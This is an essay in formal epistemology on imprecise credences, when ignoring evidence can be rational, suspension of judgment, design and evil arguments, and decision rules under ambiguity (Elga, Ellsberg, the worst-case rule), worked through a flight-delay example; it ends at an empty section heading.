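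Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) points out that hearing the end of a novel or the details of one's own surprise party isn't free, because it spoils the outcome. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz) goes further and argues that the theorem's conclusion, as usually stated, is false. There may also be moral or political reasons to set evidence aside. *The requirement of total evidence* (Schurz) defends that requirement with Good's proof, but discusses an apparent conflict with anti-discrimination demands concerning information such as an applicant's sex.

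Good's theorem does not by itself establish Carnap's principle, because the theorem is about whether to look at new evidence, and the traveller has already looked. Good replied that a person's existing evidence is like a written record, and consulting it is one more free observation. Bradley and Steele think this reply confuses a rule for forming beliefs with a rule for seeking evidence. They are probably right about what the theorem proves, but that does not affect the traveller's decision. Once she has updated on the delay, she expects to lose $28.57 by staying and $25 by switching, so by her own estimate she does better if she uses what she saw.

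All of this assumed that a = 0.8. In *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014, first presented in 2004), Grünwald and Halpern consider cases where nobody knows the likelihoods. A doctor is trying to decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis, and learns the patient's address. Tuberculosis may be more common in some districts, but the doctor doesn't know which. Many doctors would ignore the address, and Grünwald and Halpern show that this is often sensible. They judge a policy by the minimax criterion, that is, by its highest expected loss under any probability function in the set.

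Suppose the traveller has no idea about a. She can choose her policy before she looks at the board:

| Policy | Expected loss | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay, whatever the board shows | $20 | $20 |
| Switch only if it shows a delay | $30 − $15a | $30 |
| Switch only if it shows no delay | $15 + $15a | $30 |
| Switch, whatever the board shows | $25 | $25 |

Ignoring the board and staying has the lowest worst-case cost. Tossing a coin to choose among the policies wouldn't lower it further, because if a = 0.5 the board carries no information and every policy costs at least $20.

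Another traveller instead updates her whole range first and then looks at the worst case. Her credence in a fault dilates to 0 to 0.33 whatever the board shows, so the expected loss from staying could be as high as $33, and she always switches. Switching costs her $25, although staying would have an expected loss of $20 whatever the value of a. If someone offered to cover the board for $4 before she looked, she would accept. So Good's theorem doesn't hold for sets of probabilities, at least for people who decide in this way.

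Grünwald and Halpern's later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007), shows that ignoring evidence is best in the worst case if, for every prior in H that the set allows, the set contains a function with that prior under which H and the evidence are independent. The traveller's set contains such a function, with a = 0.5. The paper also compares the two ways of considering the worst case to games against an opponent. If the opponent must choose the true value of a before the board lights up, the best policy may be to ignore the board. If he can choose a after seeing the board, the best policy is to update every function and then guard against the worst case. The airline's habits were settled before the traveller arrived, so the first game seems closer to her situation. The second is more like an argument with someone who waits for the evidence before deciding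 which version of his hypothesis he meant.

The case for ignoring evidence is also fairly narrow. If the traveller knew that a was between 0.7 and 0.9, switching only after a delay would have an expected loss of between $16.50 and $19.50, and she would be wrong to ignore the board. The case also requires that the stakes not depend on the evidence. Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which the loss from a wrong prediction doubles when the observation differs from the truth, and for some priors the best policy then uses the observation.

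They also examine averaging over the likelihoods when there are few past cases. In one example, two outcomes are equally common, an observation is unrelated to either, and one kind of mistake is 1.4 times as bad as the other. Someone who started with an even weighting and has seen four past cases will sometimes mistake a coincidence for a connection, so her expected loss is about 14% higher than if she ignored the observation. But if the observation reveals the outcome perfectly, she will predict correctly, whereas ignoring it would make her wrong half the time. Whether to use the four cases therefore depends on which error one would rather risk.

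A policy of ignoring evidence also has to apply to every possible result. Suppose the true value of a is 0.8, and a nervous traveller updates her credence when the board shows a delay but ignores the board when it shows none. Her credence in a fault is 0.286 on 56% of evenings and 0.2 on the rest, which averages 0.25, although faults occur on only 20% of evenings. A traveller who ignores the board every evening keeps a credence of 0.2, which is right on average.

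Paying to avoid evidence still seems irrational to Bradley and Steele, who prefer decision rules that sometimes permit it but never require it. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) accepts that people with imprecise credences may pay to avoid evidence, but shows that they can still value it in another sense, by treating their better-informed selves as experts. Neither view changes the result for the traveller, since the theorem compares policies and she would still do worse, in expectation, by updating and then preparing for the worst. But Grünwald and Halpern's result is about what to do, so it doesn't show that 0.2 is the right credence after a delay. She can act as if she had never seen the board while admitting that she no longer knows how confident to be.

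### What suspending judgment on a hypothesis is

Philosophers disagree about what state of mind she would be in. On the simplest account, suspending judgment means neither believing nor disbelieving a claim. But Brössel and Eder point out in *A Higher-Order Credal Account of Suspension (and Other Doxastic Attitudes)* that a typical three-year-old would then count as suspending judgment on the general theory of relativity. Suspending judgment also requires having considered the question.

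On another account, to suspend judgment is to have a middling credence, one too low for belief and too high for disbelief. Brössel and Eder discuss a test case invented by Andrew del Rio, in which an urn contains at least one marble, each marble is red or blue, and nobody knows the mixture or how the marbles are drawn. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment on whether the tenth marble drawn will be blue, whether all of the first ten will be, and whether any of them will be. But if each draw is independent and has a probability of 0.5 of being blue, the probability that all ten are blue is about 0.001, and that at least one is blue is about 0.999. To call both middling, we would have to count nearly every credence except 0 and 1 as suspension, and belief would require certainty.

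The assumption of independence exaggerates the problem, because someone who doesn't know the mixture should learn from each draw. If she spreads her credence evenly over the possible proportions of blue and assumes random draws with replacement, the probability of ten blues in a row is 1/11 and the probability of at least one blue is 10/11. But the objection stands, because these probabilities still approach 0 and 1 as the number of draws grows.

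Bas van Fraassen proposed representing an agnostic's opinion as a range of credences that reaches down to 0. Alan Hájek objected that the agnostic could then never be persuaded, because no evidence can raise a prior of 0. This is a case of belief inertia. If the range starts above 0 instead, someone again has to choose the lower bound.

Del Rio also objects that a person who suspends judgment on everything about the urn would still rather bet that some of the marbles drawn will be blue than that all of them will, even though the person's range for both could be 0 to 1. This is a good objection to describing the person's opinion by two separate ranges, but it is weaker against a set of probability functions, because "some" is at least as probable as "all" under every function in the set.

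Jane Friedman thinks that suspension is a separate attitude which can't be reduced to credences. On her view it is directed at a question, such as whether the plane has a fault, rather than at a proposition. Part of her case is the Absence of Evidence Norm, by which a person may suspend judgment about an ordinary contingent proposition if there is no evidence for or against it. Del Rio (2022) explains how Friedman uses this norm in *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1*. A table could have any of uncountably many exact lengths. The probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so a person with no evidence about the table must give most of these lengths a credence of 0. By the norm, she may also suspend judgment on each of them. So suspending judgment is compatible with a credence of 0, and can't consist in having a credence between 0 and 1.

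Del Rio replies that this would allow a person to be as certain as possible that the table isn't exactly two metres long while suspending judgment on whether it is, which is hard to accept. He thinks the argument confuses two kinds of permission. The person's evidence permits her to suspend judgment on any particular length, but it doesn't require her to give that length a credence of 0. She could give two metres a positive credence and give 0 to other lengths instead. She has to give a particular length 0 only because of the rest of her credences.

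Del Rio also objects that people can lack evidence in two ways. Philo has found a ticket and doesn't know what it is for, whether it belongs to a lottery, or how many tickets might win. Sophie has a ticket in a lottery that she knows has uncountably many tickets and one winner. The norm is plausible for Philo, but Friedman's argument requires it to hold for someone in Sophie's position, who knows enough to be practically certain of losing. Del Rio still agrees with Friedman that there is no precise credence that amounts to suspending judgment.

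The norm doesn't fit the traveller's problem very well, because it applies only where evidence is absent, and she has seen a delay. She has no idea, though, whether the delay counts for or against a fault. It would be strange if she were allowed to suspend judgment when she had seen nothing but not when she had seen something she couldn't interpret. But the norm doesn't settle whether she may suspend judgment in the second case.

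Brössel and Eder raise a different difficulty for Friedman. Belief and desire are separate attitudes, and people can combine them freely. If suspension were just as separate from belief, people could believe something and suspend judgment on it at the same time, but they can't.

On Brössel and Eder's own account, a person has several strategies for reasoning, each of which yields a credence, and she gives more weight to strategies with a better record. Her overall credence is the weighted average of those credences. She believes something only if every strategy with any weight yields a high credence, and disbelieves it only if every such strategy yields a low one. If they all yield a middling credence, as with a fair coin, she suspends judgment in a strong sense. If some yield a high credence and others a low one, she suspends judgment in a weak sense, which Brössel and Eder also call ignorance.

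In the delay example, suppose that a credence of at least 0.75 is high, one of at most 0.25 is low, and the traveller has two equally weighted strategies. The first sets a = 1 and b = 0.05, and the second sets a = 0.05 and b = 1. Before she looks at the board, both give a credence of 0.2 in a fault, so she disbelieves it. After a delay, they give 0.83 and 0.01, so she suspends judgment in the weak sense. If she adjusts the weights for how well each strategy predicted the delay, her overall credence is still exactly 0.2. A single number therefore wouldn't show that anything about her opinion had changed, which seems the best reason to describe suspension using more than one credence.

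The account has awkward consequences, though. A strategy with a weight of one in a million can prevent someone from believing anything it rates as doubtful. And if a person's strategies recommend credences from 0.1 to 0.6, none of them is high, so the definitions make her a doubtful disbeliever, although most people would say she had suspended judgment. Moreover, a theory of credence has to specify how the traveller should respond to the next piece of evidence, whereas a theory of suspension only has to explain what it is for her to take neither side. She can use a set of probability functions to respond to evidence without claiming that suspension is nothing more than having such a set.

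### A designer with unknown aims

The distinction between the two suspensions matters in an old dispute about whether living things show evidence of design. William Paley argued in 1802 that someone who found a watch on a heath would infer a watchmaker, and should likewise infer a designer from the eye. Elliott Sober's *The Design Argument* (2004) treats this as a comparison of likelihoods. Sober accepts the inference from the watch because we know a good deal about what human craftsmen want and can do. He thinks the inference from the eye fails because we have no independent knowledge of what a designer of living things would want or be able to do, so we can't say how probable the eye would be under the hypothesis of design.

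Sober doesn't conclude that there was no designer. His point also counts against critics of design such as Stephen Jay Gould, who thought that the panda's clumsy "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone, was evidence against an intelligent designer. Gould was assuming that such a designer would have wanted to give pandas something better.

A supporter of design could add to the hypothesis that the designer wanted creatures with eyes like ours. This makes the likelihood close to 1 but lowers the prior, as adding immense distances to the stars did for Copernicus's theory. Or he could average the likelihood over the designer's possible aims. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a designer who wanted sighted animals would produce eyes with probability 0.9 and any other designer almost never would. If w is the probability that the designer wanted sighted animals, then a is about 0.9w. If eyes had a probability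 of 0.01 without a designer, they would favour design as long as w was above about 0.011. If natural selection raises that probability to 0.5, w has to be above about 0.56. So a rough idea of the designer's aims might be enough when the rival explanation makes eyes very improbable, but not when it makes them fairly likely.

Sober would object that nobody has independent grounds for any value of w. This is a reasonable objection to a figure of 0.56, but it is less obvious that someone needs much evidence to put w above one in ninety. Critics also point out that archaeologists can recognise a tool without knowing what it was for, but archaeologists know that the maker was human, and they can infer a lot about a from that.

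Sober compares hypotheses by their likelihoods and doesn't need a credence in design, so he can stop at the conclusion that the likelihood is unknown. A Bayesian who already has a credence in design has to do what the traveller does: widen it to a range, discard the eye as evidence or find some weights.

### Whether anyone can say how likely evil is if God exists

William Rowe argued in 1979 that there is probably no God, using cases such as a fawn that dies slowly after a forest fire. He reasoned that we can't think of any good that would justify God in allowing this, so there probably is none. Sceptical theists reject the argument. Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that if God had a reason for allowing such suffering, we shouldn't expect to be able to see it. Michael Bergmann later argued that we have no good reason to think the goods we know of are representative of all the goods there are.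 If H is the claim that God exists and E is the suffering we observe, many sceptical theists hold that nobody can judge a.

This is a strong reply to Rowe. Anyone who argues that suffering makes God improbable needs a to be well below b, and the sceptical theist can fairly ask how he knows that it is. But the reply doesn't show that a believer can stay as confident as before. Suppose her prior in God's existence is 0.9, and she thinks that suffering of this kind would have a probability of 0.9 if there were no God. If she accepts the evidence and leaves a open, her posterior lies between 0 and 0.91. As with any unsurprising evidence, her credence can rise very little but may fall a lot. She has become an agnostic, even though no one has shown that a is low. To keep her credence near 0.9, she has to discard the suffering as evidence or have some reason to think that a isn't far below b.

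Bayesian critics question whether a is as inscrutable as sceptical theists think. *Evil and Evidence* (2016), by Matthew Benton, John Hawthorne and Yoaav Isaacs, examines the sceptical theists' claims within a probabilistic theory of evidence. One simple Bayesian argument uses the fact that a prior is the average of the possible posteriors. If a world without any evil would be evidence for God, then evil must be evidence against God, even if nobody can put a number on its likelihood.

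The evidence may still be very weak. Suppose somebody has a credence of 0.5 in God's existence and would raise it to 0.9 if she found that the world contained no evil. If she had thought such a world only 1% likely, then finding evil lowers her credence to 0.496. If she had thought it 30% likely, finding evil lowers her credence to 0.33. So a theist who thought a world without evil very unlikely can admit that evil counts against God's existence without lowering her credence much.

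A strict sceptical theist can reject the first step. If nobody knows what God would permit, then nobody knows that God would be more likely than chance to produce a world without evil. This position is consistent, but the same ignorance would prevent anyone from judging how probable an orderly universe or an eye would be if God exists. Someone who replies to Rowe this way therefore can't also use Paley's argument.

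## Whether a credence may be a range, and how to act on one

A traveller who accepts the delay but leaves the value of *a* open ends up with a credence of 0 to 0.33 in a fault. Hardly anyone can state their credences to three decimal places, so in one sense nearly everybody has ranges. The philosophical dispute is about whether an ideal reasoner, with unlimited time and computing power, could rationally have a range rather than a number, and if so, how she should decide whether to board the plane.

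### Evidence too thin for a number

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, rejects ranges, but he starts with an example that makes them look attractive. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. A passer-by wonders how confident to be that the next object will be toothpaste. She has no statistics about such bags, and more computing power wouldn't make up for the missing evidence. The case also has no symmetry that would suggest a number, so 0.54 seems no better than 0.18 or 0.91. Philosophers such as Isaac Levi and James Joyce conclude that she should have a range, perhaps from 0.1 to 0.8.

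Joyce also argues that precise credences have consequences that nobody's evidence could justify. *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (Carr 2019) discusses his example of a coin from a factory that can produce any bias. Someone who knows nothing else about the coin might spread her credence evenly over the possible biases. Every number of heads in 100 tosses is then equally probable, so the probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, which exceeds the chance of rolling a one with a fair die by 1/606. She should therefore value a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads at about 17 cents more than a $100 bet on rolling a one. Joyce doubts that she knows enough about the coin to have that preference. If she spread her credence differently, she would get a different but equally exact figure.

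In a 2025 forum post, Anthony DiGiovanni argues against always going with a best guess. His main objection is that often no single prior seems to represent what a person knows and doesn't know. She can give a number if pressed, but it may reflect only her most salient intuitions. On this view, she needn't act on the number just because she came up with it.

One critic replied that this misunderstands what priors are for. Bayesians use probabilities to represent uncertainty, even that of someone with hardly any evidence, so it doesn't matter whether the evidence "warrants" a number. The critic also considered a possible argument for ranges. Someone who doesn't know a coin's bias doesn't expect the share of heads in a long series to be close to any particular value, so, on this argument, no single probability function fits her opinion. A function that spreads weight over the possible biases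 does fit it, because it treats each toss as evidence about the others, as with del Rio's urn.

The critic is right about that argument, but Joyce's is different. Joyce assumes a weighting over the biases and objects to how exact its consequences are. DiGiovanni responded by asking the critic for the prior probability that, in a thousand years, a superintelligence originating on Earth will have values close to those of people alive today, and asking why that prior would be the only accurate representation of what the critic knew. The critic thought they simply disagreed about who had the burden of proof, and still saw no compelling reason to add ranges to Bayesian reasoning.

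Another participant pointed out that people may fail to report a single prior because none represents what they know, or because one does but they don't use it or can only approximate it. The participant would treat all these cases like ranges and wouldn't commit permanently to any one prior. This is sensible practical advice, but Joyce needs the stronger claim that even a perfect reasoner would lack a single prior. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, defends imprecise credences on more modest grounds. She distinguishes what the evidence supports from what people ought to believe, which depends partly on their cognitive capacities.

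### The ends of the range

The two ends of a range are as hard to justify as a single number. Carr asks what evidence could favour giving the passer-by a credence in toothpaste of 0.2 to 0.8 rather than 0.2 to 0.80001. The same problem arose with belief inertia, where someone had to choose how close to 0 and 1 her range should go.

A defender of ranges could say that both ranges are permissible, but a defender of precise credences can say the same of 0.54 and 0.55. Elga says that on his view there need not be one correct number for each body of evidence, so two people with the same evidence may have different precise credences.

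Alternatively, the defender of ranges could say that a person who doesn't know the objective chance should always have the range from 0 to 1. Carr replies that people rarely know an objective chance (she has never seen a perfectly fair coin), so they would need this range for nearly everything they are unsure of. Yet people can surely be more confident of some hypotheses than of others without knowing any chances.

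A more promising reply is that the ends of the range are vague. We could weight each function in the set by how compatible it is with the evidence, so that the weights fall gradually towards the ends. But a rational person already has credences about which opinions her evidence supports, and Carr argues that the weights are just those credences. If she then decides using the weighted average of the functions, she will choose as someone with a single probability function would.

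Carr proposes that a person with murky evidence can have a precise credence while being unsure whether it is the rational one. For instance, the person could have a credence of 17/101 in fewer than 17 heads without thinking that the evidence justifies this figure, or that betting on the die instead would definitely be a mistake. This is a good answer to Joyce, but it doesn't help the passer-by choose a number. Carr says it shouldn't supply one, because on this view people should withhold judgment about which credences are rational.

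Her argument is strong against the claim that thin evidence requires a range, but weaker against someone who uses a range as a rough description of their own opinion and doesn't care exactly where its endpoints are.

### Whether accuracy favours a range

Joyce and some other philosophers think that the aim of having accurate beliefs should explain all rules about rational belief. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that this aim can't justify requiring a credence to be a range.

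Her example is a coin whose chance of landing heads is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.95. According to Joyce, someone who knows only this should have that whole range as their credence in heads. Suppose we measure accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and score a precise credence as 1 minus its squared distance from the truth. We don't yet know how to score a range, but suppose the right method gives this one 0.64 if the coin lands heads. A precise credence of 0.4 in heads also scores 0.64 if the coin lands heads (1 − 0.6²), and it scores 0.84 if the coin lands tails (1 − 0.4²).

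The range must then score exactly 0.84 for tails too. If it scored more, it would be as accurate as 0.4 when the coin lands heads and more accurate when it lands tails, so no evidence could make 0.4 the right credence to have. If it scored less, no evidence could make the range the right state to have, for the same reason. Schoenfield assumes that neither can happen, because her opponents believe that each state is the right response to some possible evidence. So a person with a credence of 0.4 is exactly as accurate as one with the range, however the coin lands. The same reasoning works whatever score the range gets for heads, because the scores of precise credences vary continuously from 0 to 1, so one of them will match it.

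Schoenfield has another argument that doesn't assume a single number can measure the accuracy of a range, which a defender of ranges might deny. A person whose credence in heads is 0.05 to 0.95 has the same range for tails, so her accuracy should be the same whichever way the coin lands. The same is true of someone with a credence of 0.5. If the range were more accurate than 0.5 when the coin landed heads, it would therefore also be more accurate when the coin landed tails. Then the range would be better than 0.5 even for someone who knew the coin was fair, and that person should have a credence of 0.5. So the range can't be more accurate in either case.

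But the same reasoning shows that 0.5 is never more accurate than the range. So accuracy can't explain why someone who knows a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 rather than a range. Schoenfield concludes that anyone who explains rationality by accuracy, and also thinks credences should match known chances, should say that such ranges are never permissible. She doesn't conclude that people must always have precise credences, because it may sometimes be indeterminate what someone's credence is. She thinks this is arguably different from having a definite set of probability functions.

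Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, also argue that Joyce can't combine his view of accuracy with his sets of functions. They use a theorem that imprecise credences have no strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which every person expects her own credences to score better than any others. Joyce, who knew this result, would respond by giving up the requirement that accuracy be a number, but this wouldn't avoid Schoenfield's second argument.

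According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, ranges do better under some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule, though not under most. One could also reply that Schoenfield's proofs cover only a single toss, whereas people also have opinions about long series of tosses. Suppose someone gives heads a probability of 0.5 on each of 100 tosses and treats the tosses as independent. She is 96% confident that there will be between 40 and 60 heads, and will be badly wrong if the coin's chance of heads is 0.9. But this shows only that she chose a bad precise opinion. If she had spread her credence evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, her credence in 40 to 60 heads would have been about 0.21.

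In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that, without new evidence, moving from a precise credence to an imprecise one is always irrational, but moving from an imprecise credence to a precise one can be rational. If they are right, the traveller may be able to settle on a number when she has to make a decision, even though her evidence doesn't single it out.

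### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described choices that many people find reasonable but that no single probability function can explain. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 60 are black or yellow, in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and there are four tickets:

| Ticket pays $100 if the ball is | Probability of winning | Lowest expected payout |
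| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | $33.33 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33.33 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $66.67 |

Many people prefer the red ticket to the black one, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If they were choosing by a single probability function, the first preference would mean they thought black less probable than red, and the second would mean they thought it more probable. L. J. Savage's theory of rational choice forbids this combination. In the first choice neither ticket pays for a yellow ball, and in the second both do, so Savage thought the yellow balls should make no difference to either choice.

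Ellsberg also described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. This preference for known probabilities is called ambiguity aversion. Ellsberg thought it could be reasonable, and it is easy to explain if people have ranges of credences and give special weight to the lower ends.

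### Four ways to decide

Suppose the traveller's credence in a fault is 0 to 0.33. As before, a fault will cost her $100 if she stays on her flight, and switching costs $25 whether or not there is a fault. She has two further options: she can stay and pay $14 for insurance that covers half the loss, or she can switch through a travel agent for $30. (All these prices are invented.) Her expected costs depend on which function in her set we use:

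| Option | Credence 0 | Credence 0.2 | Credence 0.25 | Credence 0.33 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay, uninsured | $0 | $20 | $25 | $33.33 |
| Stay, insured | $14 | $24 | $26.50 | $30.67 |
| Switch | $25 | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Switch through the agent | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |

Under the worst-case rule, she finds each option's worst expected value and chooses the option where it is best. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the best-known version in 1989. The last column shows these worst values. The best of them is for switching without the agent, so under this rule she should do that.

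E-admissibility allows any option that is best under at least one function in the set. Staying uninsured is best if her credence is below 0.25, and switching is best if it is above 0.25, so she may do either. The insurance is never best, because it costs less than switching only when her credence is below 0.22, and staying uninsured then costs even less.

Maximality is more permissive. It rules out an option only if another option is better under every function in the set. It rules out using the agent, because switching directly always costs $5 less. But it doesn't rule out the insurance, which is better than switching under some functions and better than staying uninsured under others.

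Finally, she can average over a first and then minimise her expected cost. With an even weighting, her credence in a fault stays at 0.2, so she should stay uninsured.

| Rule | What she may do |
| --- | --- |
| Worst case | Switch |
| E-admissibility | Stay uninsured, or switch |
| Maximality | Stay uninsured, stay insured, or switch |
| Average first | Stay uninsured |

E-admissibility and maximality differ only on the insurance, and the difference disappears if she is willing to toss a coin. If she stays uninsured on heads and switches on tails, her expected cost is $1.50 lower than with the insurance, whatever her credence in a fault, so maximality rules out the insurance too.

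Neither rule determines whether she should stay or switch. Levi's theory starts with E-admissibility and adds conditions that depend on a person's values. If the traveller cared most about limiting her expected loss, she could apply the worst-case rule to the two remaining options and switch.

The worst-case rule and averaging do give an answer, but it depends on the features of her opinion that are hardest to justify. Under the worst-case rule, she would have had to stay uninsured if her range had ended at 0.24 instead of 0.33, but switch if it had ended at 0.26. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's version of the rule excludes functions that aren't reliable enough, but someone still has to decide how reliable they must be. Averaging has the same weakness, because weights that made the average 0.8 instead of 0.5 would have led the traveller to switch.

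### Two bets and a sure gain

Elga argues that there is no acceptable way to act on a range. Suppose someone's credence in H, that it will rain tomorrow, is 0.1 to 0.8. She cares only about money, and values every dollar equally. A bookmaker offers her Bet A and, immediately afterwards, Bet B. She knows from the start that both are coming, and her opinion about rain won't change in between.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value, from credence 0.1 to 0.8 |
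| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 | $12.50 to −$5 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 | $5 |

If her credence were precise, she would accept Bet A if it were below 0.6 and Bet B if it were above 0.4, so she would always accept at least one. But E-admissibility and maximality allow someone with the range to decline Bet A and then Bet B. She would end up with nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5. Elga thinks a perfectly rational person would never do this. He admits he has no further argument for this premise, and asks readers to imagine the case vividly.

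A pair of bets like this exists for any range. For example, a ticket might pay $100 if the traveller's plane has a fault. If her credence in a fault is 0 to 0.33, she may decline to sell the ticket for $20 and then decline to buy it for $15, although making both trades would earn her $5.

Someone who declines Bet A without knowing about Bet B hasn't turned down a sure gain, but that doesn't answer Elga's example, in which the person knows that both bets are coming.

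Others think it is rational to decline both. Levi accepted this consequence of his theory, and saw no obligation to use the same probability function for both decisions. Teddy Seidenfeld, who had heard a coward defined as someone who won't take either side of a bet, commented, "I am sure that cowards may be rational." Another defense of declining is that she only misses a gain. Unlike the victim of a Dutch book, someone who keeps declining bets can't lose money. But she knew from the start that declining both would leave her $5 worse off than accepting both, whatever the weather, and it's hard to see what she gained in return.

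She could avoid the problem by always betting at the midpoint of her range, 0.45, in which case she would accept both bets. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If her evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45 in rain, it's also too thin to require her to value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45. A defender of ranges could reply, as a participant in the discussion of DiGiovanni's post did, that betting odds are a decision based on a person's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves. On this view, she can choose to value the ticket at $45 without claiming that her evidence requires it.

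But someone who follows the midpoint rule may also bet in ways that no rational person with precise credences would, a result that Elga (2012) credits to Sarah Moss in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. For example, the traveller's credence in a fault dilates from 0.2 to a range with a midpoint of about 0.167, whatever the board shows. She would therefore buy the fault ticket for $19 before looking and sell it for $17 afterwards, losing $2 for certain. This can't happen if she averages over *a* before she updates.

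Another proposal is that her range narrows when she makes a choice. Declining Bet A would narrow her credence in rain to between 0.6 and 0.8, and she would then accept Bet B. Elga replies that a person shouldn't change her opinion when she has no new evidence. On this proposal, someone whose range allowed her to wear either a rain poncho or a suede jacket would become confident of rain by putting on the poncho.

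She could instead keep her range and plan to accept Bet B if she declines Bet A. Elga objects with the case of Sally, who cares only about money. Suppose Sally has declined Bet A and is now considering Bet B. Her beliefs and her possible gains and losses are the same as if she had never been offered Bet A. Elga concludes that declining Bet B can't be irrational in one situation and rational in the other. Sally might have to break a plan, but she doesn't mind that. He compares a bare rule against breaking plans to a bare rule against breaking mirrors. He raises the same objection to the suggestion that each refusal is rational on its own but the sequence of two refusals isn't.

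His critics think he assumes too much. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that his assumptions about sequences of decisions are too strong and that someone with imprecise credences can choose rationally. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) argues that he hasn't established his principle of sequential choice. Theorists of "resolute choice", such as Edward McClennen, think that a rational person sometimes has to stick to her plan, and point out that doing so can satisfy her desires better. Here, someone who sticks to her plan gets at least one bet she considers acceptable, while someone who declines both gets nothing.

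Elga later conceded that the worst-case rule survives his argument if the person using it thinks ahead. Bets A and B have worst expected values of −$5 and −$7.50, so she would decline either one on its own. But she can foresee that if she accepted Bet A, she would accept Bet B as well, because the two together guarantee $5, whereas Bet A alone might have an expected value of −$5. If she declined Bet A, she would decline Bet B too and end up with nothing. She therefore accepts both. She doesn't need a plan, because accepting Bet A makes Bet B more valuable to her as protection against losing Bet A. She also treats Sally's two situations alike, since she would decline Bet B in both.

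Under E-admissibility, thinking ahead doesn't guarantee that she accepts either bet. Under any one function, Bet B adds the same expected value whether or not she has already accepted Bet A, so she is free to decline it in either case. If she expects to decline it whatever happens, she may decline Bet A too and again end up with nothing. The worst-case rule therefore handles the two bets best, but it causes problems when someone can learn more before she decides.

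### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

The worst-case rule recommends the choices many people make with Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, so those choices are rational if the rule is. The red ticket ranks above the black one because its worst expected payout is $33.33, compared with $0 for black. "Black or yellow" ranks above "red or yellow" because its worst expected payout is $66.67, compared with $33.33.

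The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein rejected this justification in 2009. They argued that anyone who accepts such choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as avoiding free information or letting irrelevant past costs affect a decision. The traveller who would pay $4 to have the departure board covered is avoiding free information.

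The urn shows how this happens. Suppose a woman who follows the worst-case rule owns the "black or yellow" ticket, which has an expected payout of $66.67. Before she sees the ball, someone will tell her whether it is yellow. If it isn't, she can exchange her ticket for one that pays $100 if the ball is red.

If she learns that the ball isn't yellow, the probability that it is black is between 0 and 2/3, depending on how many black balls were in the urn, so the probability that it is red is between 1/3 and 1. The worst expected payout is now $0 for her own ticket and $33.33 for the red one, so she will exchange them. She will therefore win if the ball is red or yellow and lose if it is black, so from the start she effectively owns the "red or yellow" ticket, which she considers worse. Her worst expected payout has fallen from $66.67 to $33.33, and she would pay up to $33.33 not to hear about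 the ball. Her choices are also inconsistent over time, because she now wants to keep her ticket but knows that she will want to exchange it if she learns that the ball isn't yellow.

Defenders of the worst-case rule can answer that she should choose a policy before she hears anything and then follow it. She would keep her ticket, and the information would do her no harm. Grünwald and Halpern compared policies for the traveller in this way, but it requires her to stick to a plan that she would later abandon if she applied the worst-case rule again. If she can't trust herself to do that, paying to avoid the information is a sensible precaution. But she needs it only because she follows the rule, since Good's theorem implies that she would have no reason to pay to avoid the information if she had a single probability function.

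Another answer is to allow only sets of probability functions for which her later choices match her plans. For the urn, the set would have to combine every possible probability of yellow with every possible probability of red given that the ball isn't yellow. One function in the set would then give yellow a probability of 2/3 and red a probability of 1/3 given that the ball isn't yellow, which makes the overall probability of red only 1/9. This solution therefore requires her to ignore her knowledge that 30 of the 90 balls are red.

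Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they apply a useful habit in the wrong place, so the choices don't show a need for a new theory of rationality. In ordinary life, the person who offers a bet often knows more about it or can influence the result. If a stranger has filled the urn and wants to sell tickets on black, it is wise to suspect that most of the other 60 balls are yellow. Preparing for the worst case makes sense against such an opponent, but not when nobody had a reason to rig the urn.

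A bettor can remove the worry about a rigged urn by tossing a fair coin to choose her colour. Suppose the urn contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. If a fraction r of the balls is red, her probability of winning is r/2 + (1 − r)/2, which is 1/2 whatever r is. She would have the same chance with the urn that contains 50 balls of each colour, so she has no reason to pay extra to bet on that one.

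An ambiguity-averse person might reply that once the coin has landed, she has a bet on one particular colour and again doesn't know her chance of winning. That's true, but if this bothers her, she has the same problem as the woman who wanted to exchange her ticket, because she approved of the bet before the toss and has since learned nothing about the balls.

The traveller has even less reason to assume the worst, because the airline didn't choose its habits in response to her decision. She may still prefer to switch flights because a fault would be a disaster for her, but she can account for that by setting its cost above $100, without also assuming that the fault is as probable as her range allows.

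## Experiments on how people treat evidence of unknown reliability

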